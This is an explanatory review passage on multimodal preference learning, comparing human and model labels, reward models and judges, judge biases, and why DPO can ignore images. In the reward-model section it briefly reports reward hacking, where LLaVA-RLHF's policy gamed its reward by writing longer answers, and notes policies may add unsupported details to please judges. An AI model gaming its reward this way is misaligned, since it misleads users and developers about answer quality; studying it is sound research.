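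To test whether the wording mattered, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of every pair. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, a difference of one or two of the 300 descriptions, and the MM-Vet score fell from 32.6 to 31.3. Rewriting perhaps did little harm because the rewritten sentences still contained the model's typical errors. The text before each pair mattered more. When the researchers continued descriptions from a hallucinated sentence instead of a correct one, the hallucination rate after training was 14.3%.

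Off-policy data, meaning answers written by another model, can also work well, at least if those answers are not too far from what the model being trained might have written. RLAIF-V used pairs made from OmniLMM's answers to train four other models. All four hallucinated less afterwards, and some improved more than OmniLMM itself.

### Human and machine labels compared

MM-RLHF argues for human labels on the ground that models miss fine differences between answers, and gives examples such as the unsolvable geometry problem, where GPT-4o ranked a wrong solution first. VLFeedback's 76% agreement is weak evidence against this claim, because its pairs come from twelve models of very different quality and many are probably easy to judge. On-policy training depends on pairs of answers from the same model, which are harder to tell apart.

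Li and colleagues compared 1,400 human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V with 1,400 machine-labelled pairs from VLFeedback. The human-corrected pairs raised scores on MMHal-Bench but lowered them on MM-Vet and the reasoning part of MME. The machine-labelled pairs raised scores on MM-Vet and the perception part of MME and left MMHal-Bench about the same. Neither set was better overall, and the differences probably reflect the questions more than the labeller, since RLHF-V covers only hallucination. The test also used only a small part of VLFeedback, which had little effect in another experiment until the researchers used at least a fifth of it (about 16,000 questions).

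*RLAIF-V* compares human and model labels on the same questions. LLaVA 1.5 had an Object HalBench hallucination rate of 28.5% after training on the human corrections and 10.1% after training on its own answers with labels from LLaVA-NeXT. However, none of the answers in the public RLHF-V dataset, which contains the human corrections, came from LLaVA 1.5. Using the human-corrected answers as the chosen ones in RLAIF-V's own method gave a rate of 25.7%, almost as high as with the human data. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the source of the chosen answers rather than the source of the labels.

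The same problem affects the paper's comparison with GPT-4V's labels. With equal amounts of data, training on VLFeedback led to a rate of 37.9% and training on RLAIF-V to 20.6%, but only RLAIF-V used answers from the model being trained.

Results that Yang and colleagues collected in 2025 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 also suggest that the method matters more than the type of labeller. The original model had an AMBER rate of 31.8%, which fell to 25.1% after training on 1,400 human corrections. Two other methods relied on GPT-4 or GPT-4V. HALVA reached 30.4% with 21,500 examples, while HSA-DPO reached 13.4% with 8,000. HALVA inserts errors into correct answers, so its rejected answers contain mistakes the model may never make.

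These studies do not settle whether human or model labels are better, because none compared the two on the same on-policy answers. Model labels are much cheaper. The money for 1,400 human judgements at $0.50 each would pay for GPT-4V to grade 175,000 questions. The two kinds of label can also be combined, and adding the human data from RLHF-V to RLAIF-V's own pairs reduced hallucination further.

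### What a model inherits from its labeller

Random labelling mistakes weaken the training signal, but systematic ones teach the model something false. If the labeller also expects bananas to be yellow, it will accept the wrong claim every time, and no preference pair will correct the mistake. Labellers can also be biased towards a style. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. They did not measure this, though Silkie's answers on MMHal-Bench grew from an average of 22.3 words to 27.3 after training. The drop on MME after always choosing GPT-4V's answers is clearer evidence that preference data can teach a model an unwanted style. The model had learned to give detailed answers even where the test asked for a fixed format, though it learned this from the chosen answers rather than from the grades.

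A trained model can make fewer errors than the model that labelled its data. After training, the smaller LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated less than its labeller, a LLaVA-NeXT model, on Object HalBench (10.5% against 12.6%) and in the human evaluation (44.5% against 53.4%). Checking a single claim is easier than writing a correct description, so a labeller can catch errors that it would make itself.

The scoring rule can itself change how the trained model behaves. RLAIF-V penalises false claims and gives no credit for true ones, which should make a model cautious. Yang and colleagues retested the trained LLaVA model on POPE's adversarial questions and found that its precision had risen from 89.1% to 95.0%, but its accuracy had fallen from 84.9% to 81.6%. The model answered "yes" less often, including for objects that were there. Peng and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on HallusionBench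 had dropped from 46.9% to 35.4%, compared with 47.6% for SENTINEL. They do not explain the drop, and more caution is only one possible cause.

Using two labellers with different weaknesses is one way to filter out their individual errors. Peng and colleagues found that training on pairs on which both object detectors agreed reduced hallucination more than training on pairs from either detector alone.

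## Training and testing reward models

A reward model can score answers that no person has judged. Developers use the scores to label preference pairs or to guide reinforcement learning. Scoring errors do more damage in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the policy towards answers that score highly, including bad ones that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

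In the 2023 experiments behind LLaVA-RLHF, the policy earned higher rewards by giving longer answers. To counter this, the developers gave the reward model more information to check answers against. Besides the image, the question and the policy's answer, it received human-written captions of the image and, for some questions, the known correct answer. If the captions mention one dog and the answer describes two, the reward model can detect the conflict in the text even if it misses the error in the image. The method requires images that already have such captions, and it can't help with objects that the captions leave out.

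### A single score

LLaVA-RLHF's reward model gives each answer a single score. Scoring is fast because the model doesn't have to write anything, but the score alone doesn't show whether an answer lost points for a wrong colour or a rude tone.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, try to make the score easier to interpret. Their model predicts which three of 21 qualities, such as object counting or privacy, matter most for a question. It then scores the answer on each and combines the results:

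$$R(x,I,y) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for quality $k$, and the weights $\alpha_k$ of the three qualities add up to one. For training, the researchers collected 414,200 preference pairs and kept the 321,300 for which three large models all reproduced the existing label. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes pairs that people judged correctly and a large model misjudged. Those pairs could be the most useful for training the reward model.

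Most single-score models process one answer at a time, so the image has to pass through the network again for every answer. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, instead put all the answers to a question into one sequence after the image and compute a score at the end of each. With $N$ answers, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}},$$

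where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the score of the answer people liked best. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry loss. Scoring four answers to a question about a video is up to 3.9 times as fast this way. For images the gain is about twofold, because visual tokens make up less of the input.

### A critique, then a score

The reward model in *MM-RLHF* writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. The aim was to make use of the annotators' written reasons, which a model trained only on rankings ignores. These notes were short, so GPT-4o expanded them, with instructions not to add new claims. The training loss has one part for reproducing the expanded critique $c$ and another for ranking the answers:

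$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t},x,I,y) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r(x,I,y_w,c_w) - r(x,I,y_l,c_l)\big).$$

During training, the score depends on the expanded human critique. In use, the model has to rely on its own.

The researchers tested several versions on 170 pairs from their own dataset. The strict measure in the table counts a question as correct only if the model correctly ranks every pair of answers to that question.

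| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' short critiques | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on expanded critiques | 85% | 67% |
| Human critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

Expanded critiques raised the strict measure by 17 points. The gain from the short critiques is 5 points in the paper's text but 7 in its table.

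Both gains are uncertain. The results by category are consistent with a test of only 46 questions, so one question changes the strict measure by about two points. They also imply that the score-only version got 26 questions right, which is 57%, not 50%. If the category results are correct, the short critiques did not increase the number of correct answers, and the expanded critiques increased it by five.

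Supplying human critiques at test time is unrealistic, because annotators wrote them to justify their judgements, and a critique that names an answer's error largely reveals the ranking. Still, the high scores suggest that the scoring part works well when the critique is accurate, and that the model's own critiques are the main weakness. Safety questions are an exception, since the model got only one of six fully right even with human critiques.

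The reward model also does much worse on pairs from other sources. On VL-RewardBench, another test of reward models, it averaged 51.0% across three types of task, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o. The paper nevertheless describes the model's results on both tests as comparable to or better than GPT-4o's.

### Reasoning, then a choice

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, built a judge that compares two answers, either of which may contain images, and picks one. It works in five steps:

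1. Describe the images in the question and the answers.
2. List the claims that each answer makes.
3. Check every claim against the descriptions.
4. Compare the answers on criteria chosen for the task.
5. Give each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The descriptions come first because earlier studies found that models pay less attention to an image as they write more text. An ordinary judge gives its verdict after a long analysis, when its attention to the image is weakest.

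These steps helped a little even without training. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the model MJ1 is based on, improved from 62.4% to 66.2% accuracy on 500 pairs of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning pairs. Kumar and colleagues then trained it on example analyses and with reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for picking the answer people preferred, another 1 if the choice stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and up to 0.2 for following the format. The trained judge scored 77.0% on the whole benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the original model, so most of the improvement came from training.

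Reinforcement learning may also help a judge cope with unfamiliar tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained judges to answer yes/no questions about single images, then asked them to choose between two images. On safety, the untrained model scored 73.1, the judge trained on labelled examples 49.4, and the judge trained with reinforcement learning 82.2, using an F1 score that gives both possible verdicts equal weight. The two trained judges had done about equally well on most of the tasks they were trained for. However, the one trained with reinforcement learning also wrote out its reasoning before answering, which may explain some of the difference.

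Judges don't always need to write out their reasoning. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that two small Qwen3-VL judges lost about two and four points of accuracy when they gave a verdict without a reason. But after training on labelled pairs, the larger judge was ten points more accurate without reasons than it had been with them before training. The training and test tasks had the same format, so written reasoning may matter more for new kinds of tasks.

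### What the benchmarks contain

VL-RewardBench has about 1,250 pairs of written answers, covering general requests, hallucination and reasoning. Its designers looked for pairs that several models misjudged, and people checked the labels. Multimodal RewardBench has more than 5,000 pairs and also covers expert knowledge and safety. Some of its labels come from human experts and others from known correct answers. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, writing replies that mix text and images, and answering visual reasoning questions. Human experts labelled all of them.

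The table lists the highest scores in the comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues. Random choice would score 50% on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Highest score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | About 1,250 | 82.2% | Yang and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model |
| Multimodal RewardBench | Over 5,000 | 82.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 77.0% | MJ1 |
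| *MM-RLHF*'s own test | 170 | 92.4% | Yang and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model |

On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.3%, GPT-5 72.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%. MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to be meaningful with 4,000 pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on mixed replies and on reasoning. These results are from early 2026, and newer frontier models may well score higher.

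Scores on VL-RewardBench depend partly on how researchers average them. GPT-5 scored 81.7% over all the English pairs in Laskar and colleagues' tests, but Yang and colleagues report 75.0%, the average of its scores on the three task types. Averaging by task type gives more weight to general requests, on which GPT-5 does worst.

Some training data may also overlap with the test data. VL-RewardBench includes pairs from POVID and RLAIF-V, two datasets that developers often use for training. Chen, Yao and colleagues therefore removed the shared questions before training their own judges (*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, 2026). When Yang and colleagues increased their best model's training data from 73,000 pairs to 436,000, its score on VL-RewardBench rose from 62.1% to 82.2%, while its score on Multimodal RewardBench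 hardly changed (73.8% and 73.2%). Overlap could explain this pattern, but so could extra training data that covered tasks similar to those in VL-RewardBench.

### Favouring the more informative answer

One question asked for the name of the park in a photograph of a bench, but the image didn't show the name. The first answer said so, while the second gave a name and claimed it was carved into the bench. People preferred the first answer, but a model acting as judge picked the second. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the image did not reveal the name.

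The example comes from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, in which Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are. They had GPT-4o decide, without the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time, far below chance, when they preferred the less informative one.

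This weakness is hard to see in the overall score of 66.5% because the more informative answer was the better one in 68% of the pairs. If it were better in only half of them, GPT-4o would score about 56%. Length explains only part of the problem. When the researchers used pairs with answers of similar length, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

The judges also made little use of the images. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by one point on this benchmark and three on VL-RewardBench, and none of the six models tested lost more than about four points on either. A respectable score is therefore weak evidence that a judge checks answers against the image. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to add details that the image doesn't support, much as LLaVA-RLHF's policy learned to write longer answers.

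Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct both answers using the image and merge them into a reference, then compare the originals with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, still slightly below chance, and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the others. The extra step roughly doubled the time per pair in a test with a smaller model.

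M-JudgeBench, a benchmark by Chen, Yao and colleagues, includes pairs of responses designed to test for a similar weakness. In some pairs, one response is a bare correct answer and the other is a long, plausible solution that reaches the wrong result. In others, both solutions reach the correct result but one contains a planted error, such as a misread part of the image, so a judge that checks only the final answer can't tell them apart.

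### Favouring the first answer

Kumar and colleagues reward their judge for choosing the same answer when the order of the two answers is reversed. To calculate the reward, they swap the answers and the matching parts of the judge's analysis, then have the judge redo the comparison and scores. Before they added this reward, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the better answer was equally likely to be first or second. The reward almost removed this bias. The researchers acknowledge that a judge could in principle pass this check without using the images.

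Laskar and colleagues measured this bias by how much a judge's accuracy changes when the two answers swap places. On VL-RewardBench and its translations, the average change was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 36.4 for Qwen3-VL-4B and 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. On questions about charts, the change was at most 6.2 points for any of the 15 open models. These low figures don't rule out a strong bias. If the better answer comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% in both orders, so the measure shows no bias.

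Unlike a reward model that scores each answer separately, Yang and colleagues' model can have this bias, because each answer may affect the scores of those after it. They therefore shuffle the answers during training.

### Favouring typical-looking images

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) studied judges of generated images. Suppose the request is for a bird on a rock with a tree stump behind it. One image shows a penguin with the stump behind, and the other shows a robin with the stump in front. The penguin image is correct, but the robin looks more like a typical bird.

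Six people compared 900 such pairs. The majority chose the correct image in 91% of pairs showing animals, 86% of those showing people and 82% of those showing objects. GPT-5 gave the correct image a higher score in only 56%, 51% and 54% of these pairs, respectively. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP's matching score, did so in 25–32%.

CLIPScore's results are well below chance, which points to a real preference for typical images. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because equal scores counted as failures and the model may have missed small errors, such as a misplaced stump. A judge trained on similar pairs reached 91–98%, so models can learn this distinction, but that doesn't show that it would carry over to other images.

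### Judging in other languages

Laskar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro translate VL-RewardBench into 24 languages. GPT-5's accuracy fell only slightly, from 81.7% in English to 80.6% in Kazakh, the hardest language for most judges. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8% across all 25 languages but only 62.0% in Kazakh. Gemma-3-27B fell from 50.2% in English to 40.1%. Its scores can be lower than chance partly because the researchers counted any reply without a readable verdict as wrong.

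In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected an invented inscription on a bench when the text was in English but accepted it when the text was in French. Poor translations may cause some of the errors, though. When weaker models translated the text, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4% and then to 58.1%. Translations into Kazakh may well be worse than those into French, in which case the gap between the languages overstates how much worse the judges are in Kazakh.

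### Do better benchmark scores lead to better training?

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be easy to exploit. Benchmark pairs contain answers that other models have already written, but a policy in training keeps producing new answers and moves towards those that the reward model overrates.

VL-RewardBench reports a correlation above 0.9 between judges' scores on the benchmark and a model's accuracy on MMMU-Pro when the judge picks the best of several answers. But picking from a fixed set is an easier test than training, where the model's answers adapt to the judge.

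Yang and colleagues used two reward models to train Molmo2-4B, one that scored answers separately and one that scored them together. They trained it with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Training | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Answers scored separately | 55.8% | 91.6 | 4.17 |
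| Answers scored together | 60.2% | 97.0 | 4.25 |

The reward model that scored answers together produced the better policy. It also averaged 64.8% over six reward-model benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for the model that scored them separately after training on the same data. This fits the idea that benchmark scores predict training results, but two reward models are too few to establish it. The difference in scoring method could also explain the better policy. Yang and colleagues think that comparing the answers directly gave a more useful reward, which could help training regardless of benchmark scores.

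The reward models based on Qwen3-VL-4B could help distinguish between these explanations. With these models, separate scoring was more accurate on all three benchmarks of image pairs, including VL-RewardBench (67.4% against 63.6%), but less accurate at picking the best of four answers. Training a policy with each scoring method would show which kind of test better predicts the policy's performance.

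Some of the gains on the final tests could reflect answer style. WildVision, LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench all use a language model as grader, and these graders may, like the reward model, give higher scores to informative answers. The policy trained with joint scoring kept its performance on 24 standard benchmarks, so the training did no obvious harm, but multiple-choice and short-answer questions don't test for unsupported details in long answers.

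In *MM-RLHF*, LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote up to eight answers to each question, different reward models ranked them, and the researchers used the resulting pairs for DPO. Better reward models brought only marginal improvements, and the results were far worse than with the human-labelled pairs. The human-labelled pairs also contained answers from larger models, so the labels were not the only difference. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of the smaller model's answers were wrong, so even a perfect reward model could not have chosen a correct one.

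## Why preference optimisation can ignore the image

Judges often lose little accuracy without the image, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar weakness. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a multimodal model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset. They trained a second copy on the same pairs without the images, and it scored about as well as the first on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

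The images therefore made no measurable difference to the training. This doesn't prove that the first copy ignored them, since it may have learned something different and reached a similar score. Ordinary DPO raised the model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, and 96 questions are too few to detect whether the images contributed to such a small gain. The dataset may also have been too small, since small samples of VLFeedback, the later version of Silkie's data, had little effect too.

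### Learning the wording instead of the image

The DPO loss explains how training can succeed without images. Let $\ell(I,y)$ be the log-ratio of an answer $y$ given the image $I$, which measures how much training has changed the answer's probability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, use a split much like this one:

$$\ell(I,y) = a(y) + v(I,y).$$

Here $a(y)$ is the part of the change that is the same for every image, and $v(I,y)$ is the part that depends on the image. The margin in the DPO loss is then

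$$m = \beta\big[a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big] + \beta\big[v(I,y_w) - v(I,y_l)\big].$$

Training lowers the loss by raising $m$, and it can raise $m$ through the first bracket alone. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset are usually more detailed than the rejected ones. The model could learn to give detailed answers a log-ratio of +2 and brief ones −3, whatever the image. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is then 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The pair's weight in training also drops from 0.5 to 0.38, which weakens the training signal for using the image.

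In some widely used datasets, wording alone usually reveals the preferred answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models with and without images and tested each on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on. On VLFeedback, the model without images ranked 85.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 87.1% for the model with images. The figures were 85.5% and 87.0% on RLHF-V, and 99.5% and 100% on POVID.

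The RLHF-V result is surprising because the chosen answers in RLHF-V are corrected versions of the rejected ones and share most of their wording. A model can identify some chosen answers by length, since they are longer in 68% of the pairs. But the text-only models remained accurate when the researchers balanced the test pairs by length, so they must also use other cues. In POVID, for example, the rejected answers often contain invented details unrelated to the question. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) gives a partly heuristic theoretical argument that pairs made by correcting text provide a weaker training signal to the parts of a model that process images.

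Such cues are unreliable on other data. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on pairs from their own dataset but only 68.1% on pairs from the other two datasets. On those pairs, they were 39.5 points less accurate where the text-only model was wrong than where it was right, so they apparently relied on the wording too, despite having the images.

### Adding a pair in which only the image differs

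Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, keeps the ordinary pairs and adds a comparison between two images for the same chosen answer. The rejected image $I'$ is a random crop of the true image $I$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(I,y_w) - \beta\,\ell(I',y_w)\big).$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same answer, so $a(y_w)$ cancels and the margin becomes $\beta[v(I,y_w) - v(I',y_w)]$. If the model has learned only the wording, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 with both the true image and the crop, so the margin is 0 and the loss stays at 0.69. If the log-ratio drops to −3 with the crop and remains +2 with the true image, the loss falls to 0.47. Training can lower this loss only by making the answer's probability depend on the image.

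Neither comparison requires the chosen answer to become more probable, and Wang and colleagues found that DPO often made it less so. They therefore added a third loss, called an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(I,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

The main mDPO experiments set $\delta$ to 0. The anchor loss favours a higher probability for the chosen answer but can't guarantee one, because mDPO minimises the sum of all three losses and the other two may outweigh the anchor. The table works through four possible states of a model, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

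| State of the model | Log-ratio of chosen answer, true image | Same answer, cropped image | Rejected answer, true image | DPO loss | Image loss | Anchor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Has learned only the wording | +2 | +2 | −3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Also uses the image | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| All answers less probable | −1 | −6 | −6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

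Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image loss does not follow from DPO's derivation. The term $c(x,I)$ cancels in ordinary DPO but not between two different images, and mDPO leaves out the difference. The image loss therefore lacks DPO's exact link to a reward. It still serves its main purpose, because a change that depends only on the words can't lower it.

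### Choosing the rejected image

By default, mDPO crops less than 20% of the picture. This seems to mean that it keeps that much rather than removes it, because Wang and colleagues say that the crop contains too little visual information. A random crop may still show everything the answer describes, in which case the loss treats a correct answer as a wrong one.

The choice of rejected image made a large difference on Object HalBench. After training with the default crops, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions mentioned an absent object. The rate rose to 33.7% with crops of 20–50%. With unrelated images it was 40.7%, about the same as with no image comparison (40.3%). An unrelated picture is probably too easy to tell from the right one, so the model doesn't have to learn to check details. On MMHal-Bench, however, even unrelated images raised the score, from 2.36 to 2.81. Later methods select the rejected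 image more deliberately; *PEA-DPO* (2026), for example, uses CLIP to find a masked version that has lost important content.

An edited image can also create a new shortcut if the model learns to recognise the editing. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a model that answers questions about microscope slides of tissue. Their version of mDPO made the rejected image by removing relevant areas from a slide. Their own method, Pair-DPO, used a real slide from another patient with the same type of cancer but the opposite finding. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed between paired real slides. Training only on image comparisons raised this measure from 0.072 to 0.190 with real slides, but with edited ones it was 0.067.

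The advantage of real slides was less certain when the researchers combined the image comparisons with ordinary training. Pair-DPO scored 15.3, mDPO 13.9 and ordinary training alone 12.6 on a measure that combines accuracy with how much the slide improves it, but the margins of error overlapped widely. Removing parts of a slide also differs from cropping a photograph, so mDPO's usual crops may cause fewer problems.

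### Results for two small models

Wang and colleagues tested mDPO on Bunny and on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The table gives the results as percentages. Each of the three hallucination rates is the share of answers or descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
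|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | None | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny | DPO | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny | mDPO | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DPO | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | mDPO | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

mDPO had the lowest hallucination rate on every test. The evidence is strongest on Object HalBench and AMBER, where the differences from DPO are well beyond the margin of error. On MMHal-Bench, Bunny's improvement over DPO amounts to about 13 of 96 answers, and LLaVA's improvement over the untrained model to only about three.

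Some of Bunny's improvement probably came from mentioning fewer objects, because its descriptions covered 67.4% of the annotated objects after mDPO, down from 75.6%. But the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image also halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%. LLaVA's coverage rose slightly after training, so mDPO doesn't always make descriptions less complete.

When Bunny was trained with mDPO instead of DPO, about half of the gain in its MMHal-Bench score came from the 12 questions with a false premise, one of the benchmark's eight question types. Such a question might ask the colour of a dog when the image contains no dog. The average score on these questions was 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, which is what one would expect if mDPO made the model check the image. On questions about an object's attributes, however, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and to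 3.08 with mDPO.

The image comparison and the anchor worked best together. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.28 to 2.36, and adding only the image comparison raised it to 2.50. Adding both raised it to 2.96. Domain experts who compared the models' answers preferred the DPO model's on 11% of the questions.

These experiments show that a model can learn from a common type of preference data without using the image, and that changing the loss can help. They can't show how strongly the problem affects current models, because LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and Bunny from 2024, both are small, and the answers in the training pairs came from other models.

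The source of those answers can matter as much as the image comparison. Yang and colleagues' OPA-DPO also uses an image comparison and an anchor. When they left out its supervised step, LLaVA-1.5 performed almost the same as it did with mDPO, and its AMBER hallucination rate was about twice as high as with the step included.

### Balancing the pairs instead

Researchers can also remove the shortcut from the data and leave the DPO loss unchanged. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* for multiple-choice questions about whether one object is left of, right of, in front of or behind another. Some models could always choose correctly between "left" and "right" but picked "behind" as soon as it became an option. The researchers collected 55 such cases, in which adding a third spatial word lowered accuracy by at least 80 points. Adding an irrelevant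 word such as "violin" instead lowered it by only 17 points on average.

The models' activations still contained the necessary visual information: a simple classifier could identify the correct relation from them with 99.8% accuracy, even when the models answered incorrectly. The error therefore seemed to arise in the language part of the model, as it chose between the words.

To correct it, Ma and colleagues made preference pairs from sets of four images, which showed the same scene with a different one of the four relations in each. They arranged the pairs so that every word was chosen exactly as often as it was rejected. For example, "left" is preferred to "right" for one image, and the reverse is true for another.

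Balanced pairs prevent the model from lowering its loss by favouring one word regardless of the image. Suppose training makes "left" more probable relative to "right" for every image. If the first pair, which prefers "left", then has a margin of 1, the second, which prefers "right", has a margin of −1. Their losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and the average of 0.81 is higher than the 0.69 at the start of training. Balanced pairs therefore have the same effect as mDPO's extra loss while using only the ordinary one.

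The researchers trained only the language part of each model, on 81,600 pairs that all showed the same two objects. Accuracy on the 55 difficult cases rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, counting a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every order. Accuracy also improved on other images, rising from 27.8% to 62.1% on average across nine models and six datasets with all four options.

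Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers worked about as well as DPO. Its accuracy was within 3.8 points of DPO's on six of the seven models in the difficult cases. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which reached 39.0% with fine-tuning and 84.6% with DPO, but that comparison rests on only three of the 55 cases. Imitating the chosen answers also requires the image, because the same question has a different answer for each picture. The similar accuracy suggests that the balanced data mattered more than the preference loss.

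Balancing is easy when each answer is a single letter and a computer can render any scene. Free-form answers have too many features that could reveal which one is preferred, and Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove them all. They instead gave more weight to the pairs that a text-only reward model got wrong. The average accuracy of their reward models on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

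Another option is to use the answer the model gives without the image as the rejected answer, and drop the pair if that answer is correct. *BTS* (2026) does this and gives extra weight to the words that depend most on the language prior. However, the remaining pairs never include a case in which the answer expected without the image was right, so a model could lower the loss just by avoiding expected answers. It might then deny, for example, that ripe bananas are yellow.

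### Pairs that always favour one source

DPO can also teach a model to distrust images. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave models a question with two passages that supported different wrong answers. One passage was ordinary text and the other was a picture of text. If $F_I$ is how often a model follows the picture and $F_T$ how often it follows the text, their measure of the imbalance is

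$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}.$$

A score of 0 means equal reliance on both, and a negative score means more reliance on the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever passage came last, scoring −68.9 when the picture came first and +68.5 when the text came first. DPO shifted the model towards the text without making it more balanced, and the scores became −88.1 and +65.6. Among the cases in which the model followed one of the passages, the share in which it followed the picture fell from 16% to 6% when the picture came first, but only from 84% to 83% when the text came first.

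The preference pairs probably explain the direction of the shift. In each pair, the chosen answer was factually correct and the rejected answer was the one a misleading picture supported, so a model could lower the loss by learning to ignore pictures.

Supervised fine-tuning moved both scores closer to zero, from −69.0 to −67.1 and from +73.8 to +52.0. But the fine-tuning data was more varied and included images with mismatched descriptions, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning is better than DPO. The results also may not apply to photographs, since all the test images were pictures of text.

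### Similar tests on newer models

No published work appears to repeat the no-image DPO test on a model from 2026. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO and mDPO on Qwen2.5-VL, a model family from 2025, but its five baselines do not include DPO without images.

The closest replication, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems, with a reward for correct answers. Some runs replaced the images with grey rectangles, but all the models were tested with the real images. Training with real images raised the three-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 23.8 points, and training with grey rectangles raised it by 12.5, or 52% of that gain. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend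 on the images here too, although they clearly added something for the smaller model.

The smaller model still used images when it had them. When the researchers also removed the images from the test, its accuracy was less than five points above that of the untrained model, whichever way they had trained it. A model can therefore improve without learning from images and still need them to answer. The same could be true of Bunny, so the no-image experiment is weak evidence that DPO makes a model rely on images less.

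Ye and colleagues also designed a task that requires the image. The model had to find a point in a plot from a description, such as the lowest point, and read its coordinate. The same question appeared with different plots that had different answers. After 30 training steps with real images, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training with grey rectangles instead of the plots produced almost none of this gain in any of four runs.

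## Changes to the training objective

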